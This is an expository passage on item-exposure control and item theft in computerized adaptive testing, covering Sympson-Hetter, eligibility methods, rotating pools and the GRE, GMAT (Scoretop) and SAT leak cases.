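The simulations behind the Sympson-Hetter method are slow, particularly with a separate parameter for each ability level, and they may never find values that keep every item under the cap. Van der Linden (2003), in *Some Alternatives to Sympson-Hetter Item-Exposure Control in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traced both problems to the mathematics of the method. Each round calculates K from the previous round's selection rates, which change as soon as the new values take effect. If the cap is tight, nearly every item may need a K below 1, but step 6 still has to raise some of them to 1 so that everyone gets a complete test, and those items can then go over the cap.

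The exposure-control parameters also go out of date easily. An agency that discovers a stolen item will want to remove it immediately, but the program then selects other items in its place, and their exposure rates rise. Chang and Harris found that deleting a single item made the old parameters inappropriate, so the agency would have to rerun the simulations before it could rely on its caps.

Van der Linden and Veldkamp avoid the simulations by moving the random draw to the start of the test. Before an examinee sees the first question, the program decides for each item in the pool whether it is *eligible* for that person. It can then choose freely among the eligible items and ignores the rest. After each examinee it updates the chance that an item will be eligible for the next one. In the usual case, the new chance is

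r / P(A|E)

where P(A|E) is the share of examinees who saw the item among those for whom it was eligible. If the result is above 1, the program sets it to 1.

The formula looks much like the Sympson-Hetter rule, but the rate in it comes from real examinees. If 70% of people see an item when it is eligible and the cap is 25%, the program makes it eligible for 0.25 / 0.7, or about 36%, of examinees. If the agency then removes some other items and that share rises to 80%, the program automatically lowers the chance of eligibility to 31%.

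Van der Linden and Veldkamp combine this with a *shadow test*. Tests must follow many content rules, such as how many questions of each type to include. Before each question, the program builds a complete test that follows all the rules, includes the questions the examinee has already answered, and is as informative as possible at the current ability estimate. It shows the examinee the most informative unused question from this test, returns the others to the pool, and repeats the process with the new estimate. Because every shadow test follows the rules, the finished test does too. If a question is ineligible for an examinee, the program adds a rule that excludes it. If these exclusions make a valid test impossible, the program drops the eligibility rules for that examinee, and later updates correct for the extra exposure.

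A simulation tested the method on a 50-item adaptive version of the LSAT, the American law school admission test, using a pool of 753 items and an exposure cap of 25%. Where questions shared a reading passage, the cap applied to the passage. Without control, 38 of the pool's 353 passages and stand-alone items exceeded the cap, and each was shown to 70% of examinees on average. With control, none exceeded the cap by more than one percentage point. Nearly all the exposure rates after 1,000 simulated examinees were within one percentage point of their values after 10,000.

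Because the program adjusts itself, an agency can also change the cap during live testing. Van der Linden and Veldkamp suggest lower caps for questions that are easy to memorise, or for places where theft is more likely. In *Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, van der Linden and Choi (2020) made the program respond faster to observed exposure rates. They also adapted the method to cap exposure by ability level while an examinee's ability is still uncertain.

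### What caps cost in precision

Every method that caps exposure sometimes gives an examinee a less informative item than the best one available. How much this matters depends on how good the replacement is. In the LSAT simulation, with 753 items, a 50-item test and a 25% cap, van der Linden and Veldkamp found that the caps had a negligible effect on the size and average direction of the errors in the ability estimates. The conditions were favourable because the lowest possible cap for that pool was under 7%, which left the program many alternatives, and because the simulated abilities were spread evenly from −2 to 2. Real examinees' abilities cluster near the middle, so the same items suit more of them.

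The ASVAB pools were smaller. Arithmetic Reasoning was a 15-item test with 94 items in use in each pool, and a cap of 1/3 reduced precision very little at any ability level. Paragraph Comprehension was a 10-item test with about 50 items in use, and the Defense Manpower Data Center found a more noticeable loss of precision for people of average ability. That loss is expected, because the popular items that the caps restrict are mostly of moderate difficulty. At the extremes of ability, precision stayed the same or improved slightly.

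Even with caps, the adaptive tests were more reliable than the paper ones. The researchers measured reliability by simulating the same people taking a test twice and correlating their scores. For Arithmetic Reasoning, the correlation was 0.92 with 15 adaptive questions and 0.89 with 30 on paper. For Paragraph Comprehension, it was about 0.85 with 10 adaptive questions and 0.76 with 15 on paper. These comparisons assume that the three-parameter model describes real answers correctly, but the Defense Manpower Data Center acknowledges that this is not entirely true.

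The original pools for Arithmetic Reasoning and Word Knowledge measured people of moderate ability less precisely than the paper test did, so the developers had to add items to both. The Defense Manpower Data Center attributes the shortage partly to how the items were written, with difficulties spread evenly instead of concentrated in the middle. It adds that the caps also increase the number of good, moderately difficult items a pool needs. An agency may therefore see little loss of precision from the caps because it has already enlarged its pool.

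The choice of capping method matters little for precision. Barrada, Abad and Veldkamp, in *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing*, compared the Sympson-Hetter method, eligibility rules and the simple rule that blocks an item once it reaches the cap. They point out that all three work in much the same way, by giving each examinee a slightly different part of the bank. The errors in the ability estimates differed only in the third decimal place. The Sympson-Hetter method was the worst at keeping to the cap, and they recommended eligibility rules.

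*Balancing Test Accuracy and Security in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Feng, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) controls the trade-off between accuracy and exposure with a single setting. Its program learns from past answers which questions to ask, and the setting is the size of the bonus it gets during training for varying its choices. With no bonus, it picks the questions that best predict an examinee's other answers, and with a very large bonus it picks at random. The researchers tested intermediate settings on data from an adult education test in Massachusetts, with 1,700 questions and 4 million answers. More variety always made predictions less accurate, but at the same level of exposure the program predicted better than a conventional adaptive test. However, the setting controls the average variety of the tests and does not guarantee a limit on how often any one question is shown.

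### Random selection without a cap

Su, Choe and Chang (2025), in *Bayesian model-averaging stochastic item selection for adaptive testing*, go further and make every item choice random. For each possible item, their method calculates the uncertainty about the examinee's ability that is expected to remain after the item is answered, measured by entropy. It then draws the next item with probability proportional to exp(−expected entropy), so items expected to leave less uncertainty are more likely to be chosen. Unlike earlier random methods, which needed their degree of randomness tuned, this one has nothing to tune.

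They tried it on simulated answers to questionnaires of 10 to 120 items about personality, attitudes and work, and to a set of disability scales. On the longest questionnaire, greedy selection used only 25 of the 120 items across 100 tests of 20 items each, while the random program used all or nearly all of them. The loss of accuracy was small. On a 50-item questionnaire about time management, the error after 10 questions was 0.95 standard deviations of the trait for both methods.

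The evidence is too thin to support Su and colleagues' conclusion that this resolves the long-standing trade-off between efficiency and security. An error of nearly one standard deviation is very large, so in that case greedy selection had little accuracy to lose. The formula also makes the program's choices close to purely random. When the uncertainty about ability follows a normal curve, exp(−entropy) is proportional to 1 divided by its standard deviation. An item that would reduce the standard deviation by 10% is therefore only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one that would not reduce it at all. Suppose 40 items in a pool of 400 are this useful for a particular examinee and the other 360 are useless. The program would pick a useful one about 11% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. This does little harm on a questionnaire where most items suit most people, but a licensing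 exam has to measure people of very different abilities with items that each suit only some of them.

The exposure measure also counts an item as used if it appears at least once in 100 tests. This shows that the program neglects few items, but not whether it overuses any. One of the questionnaires has 22 items, so a 20-item test shows each item to 91% of people on average, however the program selects items.

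## Rotating question pools: what simulated thefts show

An exposure cap limits how many examinees see a question, but it doesn't limit how many of them are thieves or how long the question stays in use. According to Zara, the more often an agency shows a question, the higher the probability that someone has leaked it. That probability is easy to calculate when the thieves work as an organised group.

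### What a group of thieves can collect

If the selection program shows an item to a share r of examinees, a single thief has a 1 − r chance of missing it. All n members of a group miss it with probability (1 − r)^n, so the chance that at least one of them sees it is

1 − (1 − r)^n

Kaplan compiled its GRE list from the reports of at most 18 people. A group of 18 has a 98% chance of seeing an item with an exposure rate of 20% and an 85% chance of seeing one with a rate of 10%, so lowering the cap from 20% to 10% does little to protect the item. Reducing the chance to 50% would require an exposure rate of 3.8%. For a 40-item test, the agency would need more than 1,000 items, all used equally often.

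Thieves forget some of what they see, which lowers these figures. If each thief recalls a share m of the items they saw, m × r replaces r in the formula. With 18 thieves who remember half of what they see, the chances fall from 98% to 85% and from 85% to 60%. Caveon, a test-security company, adds that items written down from memory contain mistakes and come without an answer key. But it also notes that some exams let candidates mark questions and come back to them, so a thief responsible for one part of the content can mark those questions and return to concentrate on them.

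The formula also assumes that whether one thief sees an item is independent of whether another does. In an adaptive test, this holds only if the thieves are like a random sample of examinees. For example, the very hard item from the discussion of ability-level caps goes to everyone with an ability above 2 and to nobody else, so its exposure rate is 2.3%. Eighteen randomly chosen examinees have about a 34% chance of seeing it between them, but a single thief who performs at that level is certain to see it. Thieves with similar abilities will mostly see the same items. A better organised group would tell some members to answer wrongly on purpose, so that together they see both easy and hard items.

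A cheat cares about how much of his or her own test will be on the stolen list. Chang and Zhang (2002), in *Hypergeometric Family and Item Overlap Rates in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, calculated this overlap for a program that is equally likely to pick any item. They proved that the number of items a group of random examinees have in common follows the hypergeometric family of distributions, which also describes drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back. With a 40-item test and a pool of 400, a later examinee shares an average of four items with any one thief, and rarely more than eight. Agencies can use these averages as a benchmark, because uneven use of items only increases the overlap.

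### Why a capped greedy program is easy to rob

In *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006) studied organised theft when a program doesn't pick items evenly. They compared three selection methods and found that theft could do very severe damage. Greedy selection with a Sympson-Hetter cap was the most vulnerable.

The cap gives so little protection because, under greedy selection, the items that thieves are most likely to see are also the ones that their customers are most likely to get. Suppose a program with a 20% cap draws 40-item tests from a pool of 400. Each of 150 popular items goes to 20% of examinees, and each of the other 250 goes to only 4%. Five thieves with perfect memories will see about 67% of the popular items and 18% of the rest, or 147 items altogether. A customer who takes the test later gets 30 popular items and 10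 others on average, and will already know about 22 of the 40. If the program used all 400 items equally, the same five thieves would collect more items, about 164, but a customer would know only about 16 of the 40.

Yi and colleagues also found that theft does the most damage early in a pool's life, because everyone who takes the test afterwards could use the stolen questions. If a pool runs for 90 days with the same number of examinees each day, a list that thieves complete on day 5 can help 94% of them, while one completed on day 80 can help only 11%. *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Liu, Han and Li, 2019) describes profit-driven organisations that exploit this by sending people to take the exam at the start of a testing window, memorise the items and sell them to later candidates. When ordinary candidates share questions, the leaks happen at random times,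 so on average fewer people can benefit.

These simulations can overstate the damage. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2008 paper by Yi and colleagues assumed that examinees always answer a compromised item correctly. But many examinees never see a stolen list, and those who do may not remember all of it. The simulated damage is closer to the effect on the score of someone who buys the list and memorizes it than to the effect on the average score.

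Sarı (2019), in *Investigating Consequences of Using Item Pre-knowledge in Computerized Multistage Testing*, used a more flexible model that McLeod, Lewis and Thissen had introduced in 2003. If m is the chance that an examinee uses preknowledge on an item and P is the chance of answering it correctly without any, the overall chance of a correct answer is

m + (1 − m) × P

In one version of the model, thieves are more likely to pass on hard items. The chance that an examinee has preknowledge of an item is 27% for an item of average difficulty (b = 0), 50% at b = 1 and 73% at b = 2. Without preknowledge, an average examinee has about a 42% chance of correctly answering an item with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0.2. Including the chance of preknowledge raises this to 71%.

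Sarı simulated *multistage* tests, which adapt by choosing a whole block of items at a time. The tests had 30 or 60 items, drawn from a bank of 450. Sarı divided the items into three separate sets of blocks, so that no item went to more than a third of examinees. In one scenario, the cheats knew every item in the second of three stages, a third of their test. In the others, each item in the second and third stages had its own chance of being known, which was either higher for harder items or random. Preknowledge severely distorted the ability estimates, and more so when more items had leaked. Dividing the items into three sets did not protect the scores, because the simulated leak affected all three.

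### Building pools that can replace one another

Besides capping exposure, an agency can divide its item bank into several pools. It can use them one after another, replacing each pool once it reaches a set age or has been used for a set number of tests. It can also use them all at once, with the computer assigning each examinee a pool, usually at random. Researchers call both arrangements rotation, although they protect against theft in different ways.

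Either way, the pools have to be alike, or examinees who get an easier or less precise pool will have an unfair advantage or disadvantage. Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002), in *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, developed a two-step method for building them, based on a 1950 technique for splitting a test into matching halves. To make four pools, the agency first sorts its items into groups of four that are as similar as possible. It measures the difference between two items, i and j, as

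|a_i − a_j| + w × |b_i − b_j|

where w is a weight that adjusts for the different scales of discrimination and difficulty. With w = 1, an item with a = 1.0 and b = 0.5 differs by 0.3 from one with a = 1.1 and b = 0.3. In the second step the agency sends one item from each group to each pool, choosing the combination that makes the pools equally informative at several levels of ability. It can add rules to balance question types and word counts.

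Ariel and colleagues tried this on 2,131 LSAT items, with a 24-item adaptive test and 1,000 simulated examinees. They compared simple and elaborate ways of doing both steps, including assigning the items in each group to pools at random. The results were so similar that they advised agencies to choose whichever way was easiest. Stocking recommended that each pool hold about 12 times as many items as the test, which would be 288 here, but a shortage of some question types limited the researchers to four separate pools.

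In *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions for Different Item Pools*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2014) checked whether real pools are similar enough that a candidate can expect the same score, precision and chance of passing from any of them. They studied two licensing exams. Each exam had four pools with no items in common, and the agency changed pools every quarter. For each pool, the researchers simulated 1,000 tests at each of 81 ability levels, then repeated the simulation with different random numbers to see how much the results varied by chance. They found that scores and pass decisions were comparable across the pools.

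The length of these exams depended on the candidate's performance. After at least 60 questions, the exam stopped once the ability estimate was 1.65 standard errors above or below the pass mark. A candidate who stayed close to the mark could get up to 250 questions on one exam and 180 on the other. The extra questions help decide borderline cases, but a thief who deliberately stays near the pass mark could see up to four times as many items as one who clearly passes.

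### Several pools or one large pool

Whether dividing the bank makes theft harder depends on where the thieves go. In an ETS report, *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, Zhang and Chang (2005) worked out when several pools are better than one. They measured the number of compromised items an examinee can expect to meet, and assumed that the program selects items at random.

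Under that assumption, the comparison is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agency has 1,600 items and a 40-item test, and 20 thieves with perfect memories share everything they see with later examinees. If the agency uses a single pool, each item has an exposure rate of 2.5%, and the chance that at least one thief sees it is about 40%. If the agency splits the items into four pools of 400, an item's exposure rate is 10% among examinees who draw from its pool and zero among the others.

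| Arrangement | Known items on a later examinee's test of 40 |
|---|---|
| One pool of 1,600 | 15.9 |
| Four pools, all 20 thieves in the same one | 35.1 in that pool, none in the others; average 8.8 |
| Four pools, five thieves in each | 16.4 |
| Four pools, each thief assigned at random | 15.9 on average |

Dividing the bank helps a great deal if all the thieves draw from the same pool, because they keep collecting the same items. They end up with 351 different items, compared with 636 from the undivided bank. If they are spread evenly across the pools, dividing the bank makes things slightly worse, because thieves in different pools never collect the same items. If the computer assigns thieves to parallel pools at random, they collect as many different items on average as they would from one large pool.

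Using pools one after another therefore works well against a group that steals items only once. A group that sends five people every quarter does as well as it would against one large pool, and its customers need to study only the current quarter's list of about 164 items, rather than all 636 for the undivided bank. With parallel pools, customers do not know which pool they will get, so they have to study every list.

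The case for dividing the bank is stronger when the program selects the most informative items, as most real programs do. If the agency splits its 1,600 items among four pools, the program concentrates on four sets of items instead of one. In the LSAT simulation by Ariel and colleagues, with no other exposure control, the highest exposure rate fell from 100% with one pool to less than 30% with four. Most of this drop occurred because everyone who drew from a given pool got the same first item, and each pool served about a quarter of the examinees. However, more than 1,500 of the 2,131 items never appeared, whether or not the bank was divided.

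Barrada, Olea and Abad (2008), in *Rotating Item Banks versus Restriction of Maximum Exposure Rates*, tested whether one large pool with a stricter exposure cap could work as well as rotating pools. They simulated 25-item tests from banks of 2,100 items, divided into two to seven parallel pools. Using seven pools cut the overlap between examinees' tests to about a fifth of its level with an undivided, uncapped bank, and raised the typical error in the ability estimate by only 0.02. Dividing the bank gave smaller errors than a Sympson-Hetter cap that produced the same overlap, but the differences were always very small.

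They recommended rotation anyway, partly for practical reasons. The program searches fewer items, and staff check fewer pairs of items for questions that should not appear in the same test. If someone steals the file that contains a pool, the agency loses only that part of its bank. The agency can also add a cap within each pool if it needs one.

However, we can learn little from this comparison about pools that run one after another. With seven parallel pools, two random examinees draw from the same pool one time in seven. If the overall overlap is still a fifth of the original, two people who share a pool must have about 40% more items in common than two people using the undivided bank. When pools run in sequence, a thief and a customer who test in the same month always share a pool. An agency that averages its exposure rates over a year will therefore underestimate what the thief can pass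 on. If an item goes to 20% of examinees in one quarter and nobody in the other three, its annual rate is 5%. At that rate, the harvesting formula gives a 60% chance that at least one of 18 thieves sees the item, but if they all test in that quarter, the chance is 98%.

### Letting pools share items

The pools in these examples have no items in common. Stocking and Swanson proposed in 1998 that agencies could even out exposure further by putting popular items in only a few pools and rarely used ones in many. Ariel and colleagues tested this with six and eight overlapping pools. In the more successful version, each item that had gone to more than half of examinees in the earlier simulation appeared in only one pool, and all other items appeared in every pool. Each pool then had only a few of the best items, so the program had to use more of the others. Exposure became more even, but errors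 in the ability estimates grew slightly. The researchers thought a slightly longer test could make up for this.

Sharing items also lets a leak in one pool spread to the others. Lim (2011), in *The effectiveness of using multiple item pools to increase test security*, simulated one, two and three pools built from banks of 420 and 720 items. Without leaks, several pools were as precise as one and used the items more evenly. As a worst case, Lim then treated all overexposed items as known to every examinee. Ability estimates were more accurate when each of these items belonged to only one pool than when the pools shared some of them. An agency that wants overlapping pools should therefore share only items that few people have seen, which is roughly what the rule based on exposure rates does.

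### How long a pool runs and whether it comes back

The first pool of the adaptive GRE ran for eleven months. The licensing exams that Wang and colleagues studied changed pools every three months, and Liu and colleagues analysed data from a large adaptive testing programme that changed them every ten days.

Liu and colleagues' model of how leaks spread helps to show what a shorter run achieves. It gives the chance that an examinee knows an item t days after it leaks as

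1 − exp(−λt)

where λ (lambda) sets the speed. Suppose an item leaks on the day its pool opens and λ is 0.1, so that 63% of examinees know the item after 10 days. Averaged over the whole run, 37% of examinees know it if the pool lasts 10 days, compared with 89% if it lasts 90. For a slower leak, with λ = 0.02, the averages are 9% and 54%. The model exaggerates the harm in long runs, because it assumes that everyone eventually learns the answer. But it shows why a short run helps even when thieves strike on the first day: they need time to write up the questions and find customers. They also have to do the whole job again, and pay for more tests, each time the pool changes.

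Short runs are expensive if every pool is new. At the $1,500 to $2,500 per item that Gierl and Lai cite, a 400-item pool costs $600,000 to $1 million. Replacing it every quarter would cost $2.4 million to $4 million a year, and replacing it every 10 days would cost about $22 million to $36 million. An agency that wants to change pools this often will probably have to reuse old ones.

If a pool returns, thieves who kept their records can use them again and add to them. Suppose five thieves with perfect memories take a test each time a pool is in use, and each item has an exposure rate of 10%. After the first run they have 41% of the pool. When it returns they can sell that list from the first day, which is worse for the agency than the early thefts that Yi and colleagues simulated. They have 65% of the pool by the end of the second run and 88% by the end of the fourth. Resting the pool for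 longer helps against thieves who rely on memory, but not against those who keep written lists.

The agency can make an old list of stolen items less useful by mixing those items into new pools. In the earlier example with four pools, 20 thieves had collected 351 items from one pool of 400. If that pool returns unchanged, a customer who draws from it will know about 35 of the 40 items on the test. If the agency first reshuffles all 1,600 items into four new pools, each will contain about 88 stolen items, and every customer will know about 9 of 40. On the simplified test used earlier to show the effect of preknowledge, knowing 35 items would lift an average examinee above the 99th percentile, and knowing 9 would lift them to about the 67th.

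Reshuffling makes a theft harder to contain if the agency later discovers it. If the pools had been kept intact, the agency could have withdrawn the compromised one and kept the other three. After reshuffling, the stolen items are in all four, so the agency would have to identify them one by one or withdraw everything. Reshuffling is therefore safer than keeping pools intact only if the agency is likely to miss leaks.

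*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review of software that writes test questions, cites a dozen studies of real tests in which items that examinees had disclosed became easier on reuse and distinguished less well between strong and weak examinees. The resulting error in scores depends on how many of the reused items had leaked and how much their statistics had changed. It also varies among examinees, because some don't know that testing agencies reuse questions, and some who know are unwilling to take advantage of it.

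Rotation makes stolen questions go out of date, but an agency still needs to find out which ones thieves have taken. Monitoring can help identify them, though *Upon Repeated Reflection*, a study of people who had taken the same short reasoning test many times, argues that monitoring is of little use unless the agency can replace compromised items. The study quotes the testing researchers Davey and Nering, who called the fight for pool security "ultimately a losing battle".

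## Questions shared online and reused abroad: the GRE, GMAT and SAT

ETS had been rotating its GRE question pools for about seven years when candidates in East Asia began rebuilding them online. Each pool stayed in use for two or three months, and The Dartmouth reports that ETS gave the test six days a week.

### The GRE goes back to paper

After the test, candidates posted questions from memory on Chinese- and Korean-language websites, each adding to a list that later candidates could read. Kaplan had sent employees to collect questions in 1994, but these sites relied on ordinary candidates.

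ETS discovered the leak after a sudden rise in verbal scores from China led it to investigate, Mayfield reports in *A D-Minus for Computer Exams*. According to CBS News' *Jig Is Up For GRE Cheaters*, investigators compared score changes in 40 countries and found a significant rise in average verbal scores only in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea. Mayfield gives no figure for the rise, but a leak has to be big to show up in a national average. If one candidate in ten gains a full standard deviation, the average rises by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

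Mayfield adds that verbal scores in these places rose each time ETS introduced a new pool. This seems surprising, since a new pool makes the old list of questions useless. Perhaps scores rose again while each pool was in use, as candidates posted its questions.

Bob Schaeffer of FairTest called it "ludicrous" to think that the problem would be confined to Asia, because people could read the websites from anywhere. Comparing national averages can't rule this out, because candidates in the United States who used the sites would have been a small part of a very large group, and their gains would barely have changed the American average.

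In August 2002 ETS announced in *Paper-Based GRE General Test Returning to Parts of Asia* (2002) that it would suspend the computer test in the affected places from 1 October and offer a paper test on 23 November and 15 March. Everyone taking the paper test on a given date saw the questions at the same time, and ETS did not reuse them, so remembered questions were no help to later candidates. But honest candidates now had only two dates to choose from. In South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes*, Chinese students complained that ETS had branded them as cheats, and one recent graduate said most people studied for themselves.

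ETS also planned to redesign the GRE for everyone. The Harvard Crimson reports that the new version would have run on only 35 days a year, with a new test each time, instead of on more than 250 days. Testing the same number of people would have required about seven times as many seats each day. ETS dropped the plan in 2007, after four years of work and $12 million, because it could not find enough seats and test centres. A Kaplan vice president pointed out that ETS still had its security problem. ETS's spokesman said it was watching score levels around the world for major changes, which is how it had discovered the leak in 2002.

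The affected places did not get the whole test back on computer until August 2011, when ETS introduced a different revision. *ETS offers taker-friendly revised GRE test* (Yun, 2011) reports that the new version let candidates skip questions and return to them within a section. People assigned to steal particular questions could also use this feature.

### Scoretop and the GMAT

The website Scoretop charged for questions from the GMAT, the adaptive test for admission to business school. The test's owner, the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), described the business in its *Complaint for Damages and Injunctive Relief* (2007). Lei Shi, who lived in Ohio and had taken the GMAT at least three times, ran the site and encouraged members to post questions. Subscribers paid $30 for 30 days of access to "JJs" (short for "jungle juice" or *jijing*), live questions that people had reconstructed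 from memory.

One user wrote in 2006 that the current month's JJs were the most likely to appear and that 10 to 12 had appeared word for word on his test. The GMAT had 78 multiple-choice questions, so he knew about 14% of them in advance. On the simplified test used earlier, that would raise an average examinee from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The story may be exaggerated, since Scoretop used such testimonials to sell subscriptions.

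GMAC quoted this post in its lawsuit but later played down the danger. In GMAC's *Courts Give Graduate Management Admission Council Domain Name Ownership, Hard Drive*, research director Larry Rudner said a candidate was "extremely unlikely" to see a question from such a site because the bank held thousands. But the chance depends on the size of the pool in use that month and how unevenly the program draws on it. Dozens of Scoretop members had already written that they had recognised questions on their tests.

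GMAC sued Shi for copyright infringement in June 2007. Shi never responded, so the court entered a default judgment. According to Judge Leonie Brinkema's *Memorandum Opinion* (2008) for the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, Shi had copied and distributed 494 GMAT questions and taken in at least $317,000. GMAC asked for the legal maximum of $150,000 per act of infringement. Brinkema awarded $50,000 per act, for a total of $2.35 million, plus about $220,000 in costs and fees.

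She chose the lower figure because GMAC had admitted that most of the 494 questions were no longer in use, and because it had investigated Scoretop for years without asking for an emergency order to close it. GMAC asked her to reconsider. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2008) recounts GMAC's explanation that the FBI had begun a covert investigation in March 2005 and had asked GMAC not to alert the site's operators. GMAC also said it had pulled more than 200 live questions from its pool. Brinkema replied that GMAC had waited nearly nine months to sue after the FBI's investigation became public, and she refused to consider the 200 questions because GMAC should have raised them earlier.

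GMAC said it spent $2,400 on each question, so replacing 200 would cost $480,000, well above the revenue that the court attributed to Shi. The FBI's request also put GMAC in a difficult position, because leaving the site open preserved the evidence but allowed the sale of questions to continue.

GMAC had avoided the weakness that Motz found in the GRE's confidentiality agreement, because its candidates could read the rules long before the test and had to accept them to register. Brinkema still rejected GMAC's claim that Shi had induced candidates to break their promise. GMAC could not identify any candidate other than Shi who had broken it, and had no proof that any of the 494 questions came from such a candidate.

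### What Scoretop's subscribers knew

After the judgment, GMAC seized Scoretop's domain name and a hard drive. The Mendoza School of Business reports that the drive held payment and other data on about 6,000 subscribers. GMAC emailed all of them about the investigation. Investigators matched the site's data against registration and test records, according to Fox News' *GMAT Scores of MBA Hopefuls Tossed After Cheating Web Site Shut Down*.

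GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008) reports that the council cancelled the scores of 84 people, or 1.4% of the 6,000. GMAC barred the 12 who had posted live questions from taking the test for at least three years. The other 72 had written on Scoretop that they saw the site's questions on their exam, and they could retake the test immediately. *GMAC Sanctions 84 in 'Scoretop' cheating scandal* (2008) adds that GMAC cancelled 569 score reports it had already sent to business schools.

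Some subscribers said they had believed the questions were legitimate practice material. Techdirt's *Is It Test Prep… Or Is It A Copyright Violation?* defended them, comparing Scoretop to a friend who has taken the test and mentions a few questions. The defence is plausible for some subscribers, because GMAC said most of the 494 questions were out of use, and it sold retired questions for practice itself. But Scoretop advertised the JJs as a reason to subscribe, and a member who read the advice about the current month's list would have understood why the list was valuable.

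*GMAC Scoretop investigation narrows* (Markus, 2008) quotes a GMAC official as saying that GMAC would pursue only people who had posted questions or had confirmed online that they had seen Scoretop's questions on their test. Such a confirmation proves that the questions were live, but the candidate may have learned this only during the exam, so the lighter penalty for the 72 makes sense. The rule also let anyone who had benefited and kept quiet keep their score.

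### SAT forms reused overseas

Some SAT candidates in Asia had already seen the whole test, not just the few questions that Scoretop's customers hoped to recognise. The College Board, the American nonprofit that owns the SAT, often gave a paper version of the test in the United States and later reused all or part of it overseas. Reuters investigated the practice in 2016, and Coconuts' *Students who took SATs in Hong Kong had seen questions before* reprints its main article.

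Besides the incidents the College Board had announced, Reuters found eight occasions since late 2013 when test material circulated online before an overseas sitting. EdSurge's *Reuters* (2016) gives the total as 14. The College Board knew about the problem by June 2013, when its officials counted 18 SAT forms in stock in an internal presentation and classed nine as compromised, meaning only that all or part of their contents had leaked, a looser standard than Zara's. Five of the nine were due for use outside the United States in the coming school year. The College Board later confirmed that it had reused material from at least some of them, but only in countries where it had not found the questions circulating. Its own officials had noted that this precaution was weak because Asian students often travel to another country to take the SAT.

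Test-preparation schools collected the material by sending people to memorise or photograph the test, by reading what American students wrote about it online, and sometimes by getting hold of actual booklets. After the American SAT of December 2015, someone posted a 21-page file of remembered questions. People in the test-preparation industry told Reuters that parts of that test reappeared in East Asia the following month.

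Schools turned this material into booklets of answers, also called *jijing*. Xingyuan Ding, a student from China, told Reuters that one of these booklets had given him about half the answers in the critical reading section before he took the SAT in Hong Kong in 2013. He scored a perfect 800 on that section. *How Asian Test Prep Companies Exposed the New SAT*, a second Reuters article, republished by NDTV, describes a January 2014 SAT in China that repeated reading sections from December 2012. When an international school in Shanghai questioned its students, nine admitted that their test-preparation school had shown them the entire test. ETS, which handled security for the SAT, cancelled their scores.

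Nobody knows how many others there were. Stacy Caldwell, a vice president of the College Board, told Reuters she did not think the Board had statistics on how many people saw material in advance. The head of ETS's Office of Testing Integrity put the number of cheats at "far less than 1 per cent", which is hard to believe without such statistics.

### How the College Board handled warnings

Several warnings came from outside the College Board. In September 2015 a man in China told ETS that the American SAT from that March had leaked in full and sent photographs of what he believed was the booklet. A Chinese website posted several of the test's reading passages on 18 September. The College Board reused the form in China on 3 October anyway.

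In a letter to Reuters, the College Board (2016) said that the tip had lacked specific facts and that it had no evidence that anyone knew which form it would use. The informant had stolen test material before, and ETS suspected him of seeking information for his own benefit. This was a real problem, because replacing a form after a tip confirms that the informant was right. But the College Board knew its own schedule, and if a form had leaked widely, that was reason enough not to reuse it, whether or not students could tell when it was coming.

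The letter also describes how the College Board responds to a leak. If it finds out early enough, it replaces the form in the affected areas. If the test date is close and few people seem to have the material, it may go ahead and use statistics afterwards to look for cheats. If the leak is widespread, it cancels the sitting. In January 2016 it confirmed that a form was for sale and cancelled the SAT in mainland China and Macau because it had no time to deliver another. The test went ahead in Hong Kong, which was using a different form.

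### Why the College Board kept reusing forms

The first of the two reasons the College Board gave for reusing material was equating, but equating requires only a shared block of old questions, not a whole old form.

The second was cost. People familiar with the process told Reuters that a single form took up to 30 months to develop and cost about $1 million. A College Board spokesman said that using each form only once might more than double the fee, which was then up to $54.50, plus $53 in East Asia. At that price, six extra forms a year would cost about $6 million, while the College Board's net income was $99 million in the year to June 2014, so the overseas dates alone don't seem to explain such an increase. But the College Board also reused forms in the United States, and replacing those would have added to the cost. *SAT Questions and Answers Were Circulated Online Before Tests, Analysis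 Shows*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of another Reuters story, reports that people had downloaded one form more than 53,000 times before American students took it again in April 2015.

Offering fewer test dates was another way to limit leaks. In 2013 the College Board cut them from six a year to four in South Korea, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but not in China, its largest foreign market. The College Board said it had no evidence of theft from test centres in China. Reuters estimated that the same cut there would have cost it $1.2 million to $1.5 million in revenue.

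When the College Board introduced a redesigned SAT in March 2016, it tried to keep professional question collectors out. It moved people who seemed to have no plans for college to the May test, whose questions it was going to publish anyway. But one Chinese test-preparation company sent 11 teachers to the United States, where they questioned 40 of the company's students as they left the March test.

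In 2017 the College Board cut overseas SAT dates from six to four a year for the next two school years, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *College Board tightens SAT security around the globe to fight cheating*. It also told VOA Learning English that it was developing more forms to reduce reuse, but it did not promise to end it. In August 2018 American students complained that they had been given an SAT that students in Asia had taken the year before. VOA's *SAT Takers Question If Test Was Leaked* reports that the College Board refused to discuss which forms it had used and said scores would come out on schedule.

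### A leaked form and a leaked pool

A thief who photographs one SAT booklet has a complete test form. An organiser would need about seven thieves, each memorising all 40 items on their test, to collect half of an evenly used pool of 400 items.

Leaked forms and leaked pool questions help cheats differently, even when the same share of the material has leaked. Suppose thieves have nine of an agency's 18 forms, and the agency picks the next form at random. A customer who has studied all nine is equally likely to know every question or none. If thieves instead have half of a pool, a customer who has studied that half will know about 20 of the 40 questions on the test, usually between 14 and 26.

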